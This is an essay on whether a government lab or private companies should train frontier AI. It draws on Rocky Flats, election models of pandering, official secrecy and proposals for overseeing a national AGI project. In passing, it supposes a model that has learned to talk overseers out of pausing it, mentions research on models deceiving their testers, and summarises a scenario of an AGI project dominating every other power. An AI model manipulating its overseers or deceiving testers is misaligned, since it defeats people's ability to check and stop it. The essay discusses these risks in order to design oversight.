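The 1974 law left the weapons plants outside the NRC's authority and gave them to the development agency. The part of the government that needed the bombs therefore kept supervising the safety of the factories that made them, largely in secret. Until a federal court ruled against it in 1984, the Energy Department argued that the federal hazardous waste law did not apply to its weapons plants.

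One of these plants was Rocky Flats, near Denver, which made plutonium parts for nuclear weapons. GAO's *Nuclear Health and Safety* (1988), a summary by Congress's audit agency, counted 230 recommendations from three safety appraisals that the Energy Department had carried out there since 1986. Many concerned poor protection against fire and radiation, and managers who paid too little attention to safety. The inspectors who found these faults worked for the same department that wanted the plutonium.

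In June 1989, the FBI raided the Rocky Flats nuclear weapons plant in the bureau's first raid on another federal agency (Young, 2026, *FBI raids the Rocky Flats nuclear weapons plant in 1989*). Staff thought agent Jon Lipsky had come for a briefing on ecoterrorism, but he had dozens of investigators from the FBI and the EPA ready to search the plant.

After its own six-week investigation, the Energy Department concluded that the Rocky Flats plant posed no imminent threat to public health, but it doubted its measurements of plutonium in the air. According to the Los Angeles Times' *No Imminent Threat Found at Rocky Flats*, the air samplers were out of date, often broke down and were in the wrong places. Officials had been using these unverified readings to reassure the people of Denver.

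Private contractors ran Rocky Flats, so its failures can't be blamed on public operation alone. The government owned the site, decided how much plutonium work it wanted and set most of the safety rules. Rockwell, an aerospace company, managed the plant for a fee, and another contractor, EG&G, replaced it after the raid. The arrangement may have combined the weaknesses of both sides, because the contractor had reasons to please a customer that mostly wanted weapons. Soon after the raid, the energy secretary, James Watkins, ordered that at least 51 per cent of such contractors' performance fees depend on safety, health and the environment.

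The grand jury that heard the evidence (Special Grand Jury 89-2, 1992) accused the Energy Department, both contractors and many of their employees of running an "on-going criminal enterprise". No court tested that accusation. Rockwell pleaded guilty to ten environmental crimes and paid $18.5 million, but prosecutors charged no one at the department. That fits Konisky and Teodoro's view that governments find it easier to punish companies than each other, although the investigation began when one part of the government raided another.

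The Rocky Flats plant stopped making plutonium parts in 1989. GAO's *Accelerated Closure of Rocky Flats*, from 1999, still put its annual budget at nearly $700 million, about two thirds of which went on keeping the site reasonably safe and secure rather than on cleaning it up. The Energy Department has put the whole clean-up at about $7 billion. A government lab could run up a similar bill if it trained dangerous models and then had to guard their weights for decades.

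The clean-up went better than the years of production, and under different rules. According to GAO, the Energy Department worked under a legally binding agreement that gave roles to two outside regulators, the EPA and the state of Colorado. The contractor, Kaiser-Hill, earned more if it finished early and under budget. GAO's *Nuclear Cleanup Of Rocky Flats* (2006) reported that Kaiser-Hill declared the work complete in October 2005, much earlier and more cheaply than the department had expected. A private company with a strong reason to save money had done a dangerous job on government land, under terms that outsiders could enforce. The department kept some of its old habits, though, and GAO criticised it for not independently checking some of the key data behind its controls.

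### A government that trains models and regulates them

This evidence doesn't establish that either public or private operators are safer. The facilities are too different from AI labs, and hardly any of the studies measure catastrophes. The evidence does suggest that who enforces the rules may matter more than who owns the plant. Profit-seeking owners seem to have run reactors safely under a regulator that could close them, while a government department did badly when it supervised itself. The evidence also suggests that states enforce rules less readily against themselves, which weakens the case for trusting a government lab because it is public.

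The lab would also affect how everyone else is regulated. In 1977, James Q. Wilson and Patricia Rachal warned that "large-scale public enterprise and widespread public regulation may be incompatible", a line that Konisky and Teodoro quoted nearly forty years later. Wilson and Rachal thought that people who wanted more regulation might have to leave daily management in private hands.

In *The National Security Case for Public AI*, the Vanderbilt proposal that Lockwood criticised, Sitaraman and Pascal want the government both to build and run its own AI systems and to regulate private AI companies the way it regulates public utilities. They argue that a government with its own AI staff could judge private companies' systems more accurately and would be less likely to overpay for them.

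They are probably right about expertise. A public lab could also remove some of the companies' excuses. If a company told the regulator that a safety test was too slow or expensive to use on a frontier model, but the government's lab had been using it for a year, the regulator could require the test with much more confidence.

But a government with its own frontier programme would have a reason to avoid some rules. Suppose a regulator wanted to stop all training above a certain scale until researchers could reliably detect deception. That rule would also stop the government's lab, perhaps just after a president had promised the lab would beat China. The government could weaken the rule for everyone, or it could exempt its lab, as Congress exempted the Tellico Dam. If it exempted the lab, companies would ask why they had to obey a rule that the state's own experts had found too strict.

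A government lab could handle its own models perfectly and still do more harm than good if it made the government slightly less willing to stop a dangerous commercial model, because companies train many more frontier models than a government lab would. That reduced willingness counts as part of the harm (A) in the rough condition for training, p × G > A.

Congress could reduce the conflict by giving the two jobs to separate agencies from the start. The Department of Energy could run the lab, for example, while the Commerce Department regulated the companies. That would resemble the division of 1974, but it would repeat the mistake made with the weapons plants if the regulator had no authority over the government's own lab. The regulator would need the power to inspect the lab's secret work and halt its training runs. Because the president would still control both departments, the regulator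 would be more independent as a commission whose members the president couldn't easily dismiss.

A government lab could even reduce the state's existing access to companies' models. Companies that now let government testers in voluntarily might be much less willing to do so if the government were training a competing model and its researchers could learn from what the testers saw. Congress could forbid the testers to share companies' secrets with the lab, but then the lab's researchers would know less about the models most people use.

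## Does public accountability make the argument stronger or weaker when a state makes it?

Supporters of public AI labs use the word "accountability" to claim both that voters can give a government the right to take risks with their lives and that a government that answers to voters will take fewer of those risks. Either claim could be true without the other. Voters might elect a president who promised to race for the most powerful AI, and the resulting lab would have their permission but still be reckless. A company might build a model without anyone's permission but be very careful with it.

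### The right to take the risk

None of the four premises of the frontier argument concerns permission. If p × G > A, the research probably does more good than harm, but that doesn't give a lab permission to do it, just as a surgeon who is right about an operation still needs the patient's consent. A democratic government can argue that voters chose the people who approved its lab and can replace them. Anthropic's directors answer to a trust, the founders and the shareholders, and the rest of the public had no part in choosing any of them.

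Public accountability is much of the reason Schneier and Sanders favour public ownership. In August 2026 they proposed that if OpenAI and Anthropic failed in the financial markets, the American government should turn them into national labs "operated under democratic control". They would split each company in two. Congress would oversee the part that develops new models, as it already oversees a $200 billion research portfolio, while local or regional bodies would run the data centres like water or power utilities. The public could then decide what AI was for. Schneier and Sanders would like the public to choose usefulness over AGI, which they consider fanciful, and to limit training according to its costs and benefits.

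Investors have not rejected Anthropic, whose share offering three months later broke records. The proposal is also a rather poor fit for a government safety lab. Schneier and Sanders expect democratic oversight to make the most important models "open, transparent and responsive". A lab that makes useful products could meet that expectation, but a lab that studies dangerous models on sealed computers would have to hide much of its work from the voters who are supposed to control it.

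A company can have democratic permission too. If Congress passed a law that let companies train frontier models on certain conditions, a company that met them would have much the same permission as the owner of a nuclear plant. Congress hasn't passed such a law, so for now AI companies can train these models mostly because nobody has stopped them.

Legitimacy is only one part of what people want from an AI project. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) ranked three kinds of Western project on seven properties. One kind, the allied project, would be a partnership between the United States, its allies and private companies.

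| Property | Best | Second | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legitimacy | Allied | National | Private |
| Security | National | Allied | Private |
| Safety | Allied | National | Private |
| Low risk of a race | Allied | Private | National |
| Low risk of conflict | Allied | Private | National |
| Low risk of misuse | Allied | Private | National |
| Feasibility | Private | National | Allied |

These ranks are Belfield's judgements rather than measurements, and he didn't expect them to settle the debate. He used "legitimate" to mean that people widely accept the process as fair and that it spreads the benefits broadly. He thought advanced AI might change society so much that developing it required democratic consent.

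Belfield ranked the national project above the private one on legitimacy, security and safety, but below it on everything else. He worried that other countries would see it as a threat and respond by racing or even fighting, and that a government might use its model to undermine democracy at home. Someone could therefore agree that a government has a better right than a company to build a powerful model and still hope that it doesn't build one. He ranked the national project as safer because companies face market pressure and don't bear all the harm from their accidents, and these reasons have little to do with elections.

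### People without a vote

An American election can give permission only on behalf of Americans. Bostrom (2025), in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, notes that a nationalised American project would exclude 95.8 per cent of the world's population from ownership and influence. A bad enough accident could kill any of them. Governments have imposed risks on people outside their electorates before. In 1954 an American hydrogen bomb test in the Pacific scattered fallout over Marshall Islanders and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat, none of whom could vote against the officials who had ordered it.

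Bostrom would leave AI development to regulated companies and encourage people and governments worldwide to buy shares in them. The host government could still block an unsafe product or stop development until a company met its safety standards, but it would promise not to nationalise the company.

Bostrom compared global share ownership with a national project using the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that runs from 0, when everyone has the same amount, to nearly 1, when one person has everything. If every American had an equal stake in a national project and everybody else had none, the coefficient would be about 0.96. He estimated that the coefficient for global share ownership was perhaps 0.90 to 0.92, still extremely unequal but slightly less so. Taxes on the companies' profits would spread the benefits further.

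That comparison is more about money than consent. The richest 1 per cent own almost half of the world's wealth, and people with no savings would gain no say. Even shareholders may have little say. Anthropic's founders can outvote its outside investors, and in Bostrom's own illustration some shares carry 1,000 times as many votes as others. Most people also buy shares to make money, so adding a million foreign shareholders to a company might just add a million people who would lose from a pause.

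Other proposals would bring in foreign governments instead of investors. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) considered an extreme case in which the first project to build AGI improves it so fast that the project can dominate every other power and becomes, in effect, a world government. Company boards are not designed to restrain political power, and a chief executive with that much power could outwit, collude with or ignore the board. In Forethought's view, this possibility made a government-led project more desirable, preferably one run by several democracies, so that the others could resist if one became authoritarian.

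Forethought held these views weakly and did not claim that they settled who should build AGI. It also noted that a private company is the developer least likely to end up ruling the world, because its own government has far more force and can take it over. No one within the country could take over a government's project, so other countries might have to restrain it by threatening war or cutting off its chipmaking supplies.

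An allied project would represent more people, but perhaps not many more. Belfield expected the American government to make the final decisions after consulting its allies, who could object or leave. Forethought's coalition would exclude authoritarian countries, so more than a billion Chinese people would share the risk without being represented. Forethought wanted outsiders to receive large benefits and credible promises that the coalition would respect their sovereignty. This would compensate outsiders without obtaining their consent, but it may be the most that anyone can realistically offer.

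### When elections improve a decision

Whether voters make a lab safer depends on how officials behave when they know more than the voters do. Maskin and Tirole studied this with a simple model in *The Politician and the Judge* (2004). An official chooses between two options, once now and again later. The official knows which option is better for the public. Voters don't know, but they have an opinion, which is right with probability p (not the p in p × G > A). The official shares the public's interests with probability q, and otherwise prefers the wrong option.

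An insulated official, the "judge" of the title, keeps the job for both decisions whatever happens. This official can ignore public opinion and is right with probability q each time. An elected official, the "politician", faces an election between the two decisions. If the politician cares more about keeping office than about getting the first decision right, and voters won't learn how it turned out until after the election, the politician panders, doing what voters want even when it is wrong. This works because voters can check only whether the politician did what they wanted. With pandering, the first decision is right with probability p. No election follows the second decision, so it is right with probability q.

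If p = 0.6 and q = 0.7, the insulated official gets the first decision right 70 per cent of the time and the elected one 60 per cent. Swapping the two values swaps the results. The table shows the average number of right decisions out of two for these and some other cases from the model.

| Who decides | p = 0.6, q = 0.7 | p = 0.7, q = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Voters, by referendum | 1.2 | 1.4 |
| Insulated official | 1.4 | 1.2 |
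| Elected, office matters most, results late | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| Elected, decision matters most, results late | 1.44 | 1.30 |
| Elected, office matters most, results early | 1.7 | 1.6 |

An elected official who panders is never the best choice. If the public knows better, it should hold a referendum, and if officials know better, it should let them decide without facing re-election. Elections work better when politicians care more about the decision than the job, because voters can then learn something about them from their choices. Voters keep politicians who agreed with them and replace the rest. Since voters are right more often than not, a bad official is more likely to lose the job than a good one.

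Elections help most when voters find out the result in time. Call the chance of that f, and suppose the politician values staying in office δ times as much as getting their way on the first decision. The politician will then make the right first decision if

δ × f > 1.

A politician who cares twice as much about staying in office (δ = 2) will do the right thing if voters have a better than even chance of learning the truth before they vote, even when the politician's own interests conflict with the public's. Maskin and Tirole's later paper, *Pandering and Pork-Barrel Politics*, similarly found that an elected official may be more careful with government money when voters can see the deficit, but overspends when they can't.

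How well public accountability works for a government lab depends on the danger. If officials ignore a warning that a model can hack hospitals, an attack might make the news well before the next election. But if they cancel research into whether models deceive their testers, the harm might come ten years later, and voters tend not to reward prevention anyway. Elections should therefore make a lab much more careful about quick, visible failures than about slow or hidden ones, and the profit motive has much the same weakness.

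Maskin and Tirole also considered officials who must spend time or money to find out which option is right. A politician who plans to follow public opinion has less reason to do this, and may spend the money on opinion polls instead. They concluded that appointed officials might be best placed to make highly technical decisions. But they wanted elected officials to make the most important decisions, because a president deciding whether to go to war may think more about their place in history than about the next election. The decision to train a dangerous frontier model is both highly technical and very important, so the theory gives reasons for assigning it to either kind of official.

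The insulated official in the model is also freer than a real one would be. The head of a government lab might owe the job to the president, or hope to get a well-paid job at an AI company later. Anthropic's trustees may be closer to the model's insulated official, since they have no shares in the company and don't need votes.

Legislators who oversee the lab can also pander. *Individual accountability, collective decision-making* extends this kind of model to legislatures and finds that politicians sometimes have a reason to misrepresent their private evidence so that colleagues will adopt a popular policy. That would be especially worrying on a committee overseeing a secret lab, because colleagues outside the committee couldn't check what its members told them.

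### Do voters want AI slowed?

Pandering to voters would make a lab safer if they were more cautious than their officials, and American voters currently seem to be. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports a late-September poll of 2,140 adults, in which 64 per cent thought AI was developing too quickly in the United States and only 8 per cent too slowly. Majorities of both Democrats (76 per cent) and Republicans (54 per cent) said too quickly. In May, an Economist/YouGov poll found that 71 per cent of Americans thought so, according to Tech Newsday's *Majority of Americans say AI is moving too fast, poll finds* (2026).

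About eight in ten adults in the September poll said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. Slightly under half said the same about competing with China (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*).

The president did not follow them. On 13 September, the day after Amodei called for the industry to slow down, Trump told reporters that "whoever wins with AI wins" and blamed the warnings on "negative forces" (Superville and Tang, 2026, *Trump downplays the need to check AI development*). In the poll, 67 per cent of adults disapproved of how he was handling AI.

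Trump can't run for president again, so he resembles the official in Maskin and Tirole's model who faces no further election and acts on personal preference. *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* (Garekar, 2026) described Congress that month as divided and inactive on AI regulation, even though its members had an election coming in November. Voters had no obvious way to punish members for this inaction. When the pollsters asked which party would handle AI better, 23 per cent chose the Democrats, 21 per cent chose the Republicans and 39 per cent trusted neither. Real voters, unlike those in the model, also choose a candidate on many issues at once, and can't remove someone over AI alone.

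Even a politician who wanted to follow these polls would have trouble applying them to a government lab. Many people worry about their jobs or about data centres raising their electricity bills. Someone who thinks AI is moving too fast might want the government to close its frontier lab, or to double its budget so that safety research can catch up. The public may well be right that AI should slow down, which would make p high on that question, but its opinion on whether a particular model is safe enough to train further is probably little better than chance.

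It is also unclear whether Americans have given permission for a government lab, because people can distrust companies, or want a share of their profits, without wanting the government to build more powerful models itself. Stanciuc (2026), in *69% of Americans back public ownership of big AI firms*, reported that 69 per cent would support forcing AI companies to hand half their stock to a public fund. People's Policy Project's *Popularist Public Ownership* (2026), which argues for public ownership, cited a poll its author had commissioned in which far more Democratic voters supported public ownership and operation of AI than opposed it. Gallup (2026) reported that only 27 per cent of Americans trust businesses to use AI responsibly, down from 31 per cent in 2025.

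### What outsiders can do about a bad decision

Formally, a government lab answers to many more people than a company does. A legislature can question its director, cut its budget or change its mandate. Public auditors can inspect it and publish what they find, as the GAO did at Rocky Flats. Under the Freedom of Information Act, anyone can ask an American agency for its records and sue if it refuses, but the act doesn't cover private companies such as Anthropic.

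Governments tend to enforce rules weakly against themselves, and they have legal immunities that companies lack. Americans can sue the federal government only where it has agreed to let them. The Federal Tort Claims Act allows many negligence claims but exempts decisions that involve policy judgements.

In 1984 a federal judge ruled that the government had negligently failed to warn people living downwind of the Nevada nuclear tests about fallout, and awarded damages to some of the cancer victims and their families. An appeals court overturned the ruling in 1987 because it considered the government's decisions about the tests covered by that exemption. Congress set up a compensation scheme in 1990, 28 years after the last above-ground test in Nevada. A government lab could probably claim the same exemption for a decision to train a dangerous model.

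A company has no such immunity. People it injures can sue for damages, though the worst disasters would cost far more than it could pay. A court can also order it to hand over internal emails. A California law passed in 2025 makes large AI developers publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents to the state. A listed company must also disclose important risks to its investors. Regulators can fine a company, and its customers can leave, though few customers would leave over a small chance of catastrophe.

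For people outside the United States, a company may be much easier to hold to account than the American government. According to Bostrom, a foreign government could buy voting shares in an AI company, regulate the company's products domestically, or stop it from doing business in the country. It could also sue a public benefit corporation for neglecting its mission, though to sue Anthropic it would first have to buy about $2 million of shares. None of this would work on an American government lab that sold nothing and kept its models in sealed data centres, so a foreign government could do little except complain to Washington. The American state may have a better claim than Anthropic to impose risks on Americans, but it may also be less accountable to almost everyone else.

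### What secrecy does to public oversight

Legislators, auditors and judges can't use their powers over a lab if they don't know what it is doing. Only a handful of congressional leaders knew that the Manhattan Project existed, and they had very little information about it. Vice-President Harry Truman didn't learn about the bomb project until Franklin Roosevelt's death made him president, less than four months before the United States used the bomb.

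The political theorist Rahul Sagar argued in *Secrets and Leaks* (2013) that this problem goes well beyond wartime. Governments need some secrets for national security, but can use the same secrecy to hide wrongdoing. Lawmakers and judges are supposed to prevent that, but they often lack the relevant information and can't tell how much harm releasing it would do, so they tend to accept what the executive tells them.

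A case from 1953 shows how this happens. A bomber carrying secret equipment had crashed in Georgia, killing three civilians whose widows sued the government. The government refused to show the accident report even to the judge, saying disclosure would endanger national security, and the Supreme Court accepted that. The report, which the Air Force declassified decades later, described maintenance failures and contained hardly anything that looked secret.

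A safety lab would have the strongest reasons for secrecy about its most dangerous models. It could publish a report on a mediocre model online, but if a model could help someone make a virus, only a few people with clearances might see the report. Public oversight would therefore be weakest for the models that could do the most harm.

Sagar doubted that an independent panel with access to everything would solve the problem. Its members would need a lot of political knowledge to tell whether officials were hiding a crime or a delicate negotiation. They would also have to weigh secrecy against public debate, which nobody can do objectively. Politicians would try to capture the panel, and because it would meet in secret, citizens couldn't tell whether they had succeeded. He thought these doubts were supported by the criticism of America's secret surveillance court in 2013, after Edward Snowden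 revealed some of what it had approved.

Sagar concluded that the public learns about concealed abuses mainly through leaks, although leakers may have partisan motives and the public can't easily tell which leaks to believe. He held that a justified leak must, among other conditions, reveal an abuse of public authority, rest on clear and convincing evidence and not threaten public safety disproportionately. A researcher who leaked an AI lab's suppressed safety report might meet these conditions, but one who leaked a model's weights hardly would. Clear evidence would often be missing because experts disagree about how dangerous a given model is. Someone who leaks classified information can go to prison, while an employee who reveals a company's secrets more often faces dismissal or a lawsuit.

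Aftergood (2014), reviewing Sagar's *Secrets and Leaks*, thought Sagar had given up on official remedies too early. From 1996 to 2012, a government appeals panel completely overturned agencies' classification decisions in 27 per cent of the cases it reviewed and partly overturned them in another 41 per cent. Congress also forced agencies to release millions of pages about President Kennedy's assassination, often against the wishes of the people who had classified them.

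These examples show that officials can make other officials release information. But the panel can hear an appeal only after someone has requested a document, which is hard to do if nobody outside the lab knows it exists. The Kennedy records came out decades after the event. If a lab trains a new model every few months, a successful appeal five years later would do almost nothing for safety.

Companies also keep secrets and would rather not publish evidence that their products are dangerous. But a government that regulates a company has less to lose from exposing that company's failures. If the government runs the lab, the officials who decide what to declassify may be the ones the information would embarrass.

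### Thierer's objection and a design for oversight

Some critics think political control is the problem and that more of it won't make a lab safer. Adam Thierer made this case in *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence*, published in June 2026 by the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank. He argued that everything from partial public stakes to outright nationalisation assumes AI is too important to leave to competitive markets. In his view, markets try many ideas and drop the ones that fail, while officials who owned AI systems would have to decide in advance which firms to support and which technical solutions to develop. He also saw government control as a threat to free speech, and preferred broad taxes and generally applicable regulation.

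Much of this is an argument against nationalising the industry. A government lab working alongside private companies would leave the market in place. But Thierer's point about choosing technical solutions matters for safety research, because nobody knows which approach will work. A national lab could waste years if its director backed the wrong approach, while rival companies might have tried several.

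In *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) took no position on whether the American government should take direct control of AGI development, but proposed ways to make such a project safer. She recommended giving each safety research agenda its own team. This would keep some of the variety that Thierer values, though the teams would still depend on one source of money.

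Her design has seven safety features, starting with rules for passing on bad news. Technical teams would report to the project's leaders at regular intervals, whenever they scaled up training by a set amount, and whenever a model showed a dangerous ability on a set list. Urgent warnings would travel through something like the system that American agencies use to alert the president to threats. In its first year, that system cut the average delay from nine and a half hours to less than one. Staff who disagreed with a safety decision could anonymously take the dispute to a panel through a representative.

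The second feature is a set of rules for pausing. Any technical employee could stop a training run at once, as any worker on a Toyota production line can stop the line by pulling a cord. More senior people would have to approve a longer pause. The person on duty to carry out these requests would have no contact with the model, in case it had learned to dissuade people. The president could also order a halt.

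The third is a civilian board of technical experts with legal authority from Congress. Before the project started training a model, used it internally or gave it new permissions, the technical team would have to present a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that going ahead was safe enough. A supermajority of the board would have to agree. Hastings-Woodhouse doubted that anyone could yet write a complete safety case for models much more advanced than those of 2025, so she expected the project to need pauses.

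The remaining features are internal auditors and a separate team to estimate the risk of catastrophe, a division to track foreign rivals and plan for crises with them, research into how to verify international agreements, and limits on how far AI systems may speed up the project's own research.

This is much stricter than Anthropic's current policy, which allows the company to continue in a close race against careless competitors. Hastings-Woodhouse argued that a single national project could set firm limits because it would have no domestic rivals. A government safety lab that worked alongside the companies would not have that advantage, and either kind of project might still accept more risk to stay ahead of China.

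The law also has gaps. She noted that nobody had tested whether whistleblower laws protect employees who use these internal dissent channels. Contractors have legal protection if they report "a substantial and specific danger" to public health or safety, but an AI researcher may have only a well-founded suspicion. One proposal would protect anyone who reasonably believed that speaking up would make a catastrophe less likely.

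The board is probably the most valuable part of the design, and it works by making the project less accountable to voters. Its members resemble Maskin and Tirole's judge, who can make an unpopular decision and keep the job. Sagar's objection to secret panels would also apply to them. If the board approved a dangerous training run in secret, the public might have no way to tell whether it had weighed the evidence or given in to the president.

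### Dividing the decisions

Dividing decisions between Congress and the lab's board could reduce both problems. Congress could set a limit on risk, and the board would decide whether each model met it. How much risk to accept is largely a question of values, which voters are as well placed as anyone to answer through their representatives. American nuclear regulators already use such a limit. As Hastings-Woodhouse noted, reactor designs must show that a large meltdown would happen less than once in 10,000 years. This division would also fit Maskin and Tirole's view that insulated officials should have less discretion than elected ones. However, nobody can yet calculate the risk from a frontier model that precisely, so the board would have to rely heavily on judgement for some time.

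Voters would also need to know how well their representatives had handled the lab. Outside auditors with security clearances could publish their assessment a few months before each election. Maskin and Tirole saw such auditors as a way to make voters more likely to learn the truth in time, and suggested keeping them unelected because an auditor who needed votes might pander too. Even a secret lab could reveal how often it had paused, how often the board had refused permission, and how many employees had formally objected.

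Public accountability makes the state version of the frontier argument stronger if voters can learn about serious failures before they next vote, and if the lab's board can refuse the president without being fired. It makes the argument weaker if the work is secret, any harm appears late, and the politicians in charge want to win a race. The lab then has to look successful to the people who fund it, while the public can't find out whether it is safe.

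To have a right to impose the risk, the government would also need to offer something to the people abroad who share it. It could let foreign inspectors into the lab or give up its immunity from claims for damages. This may be the hardest condition to meet, because no American politician is likely to lose an election for ignoring it.
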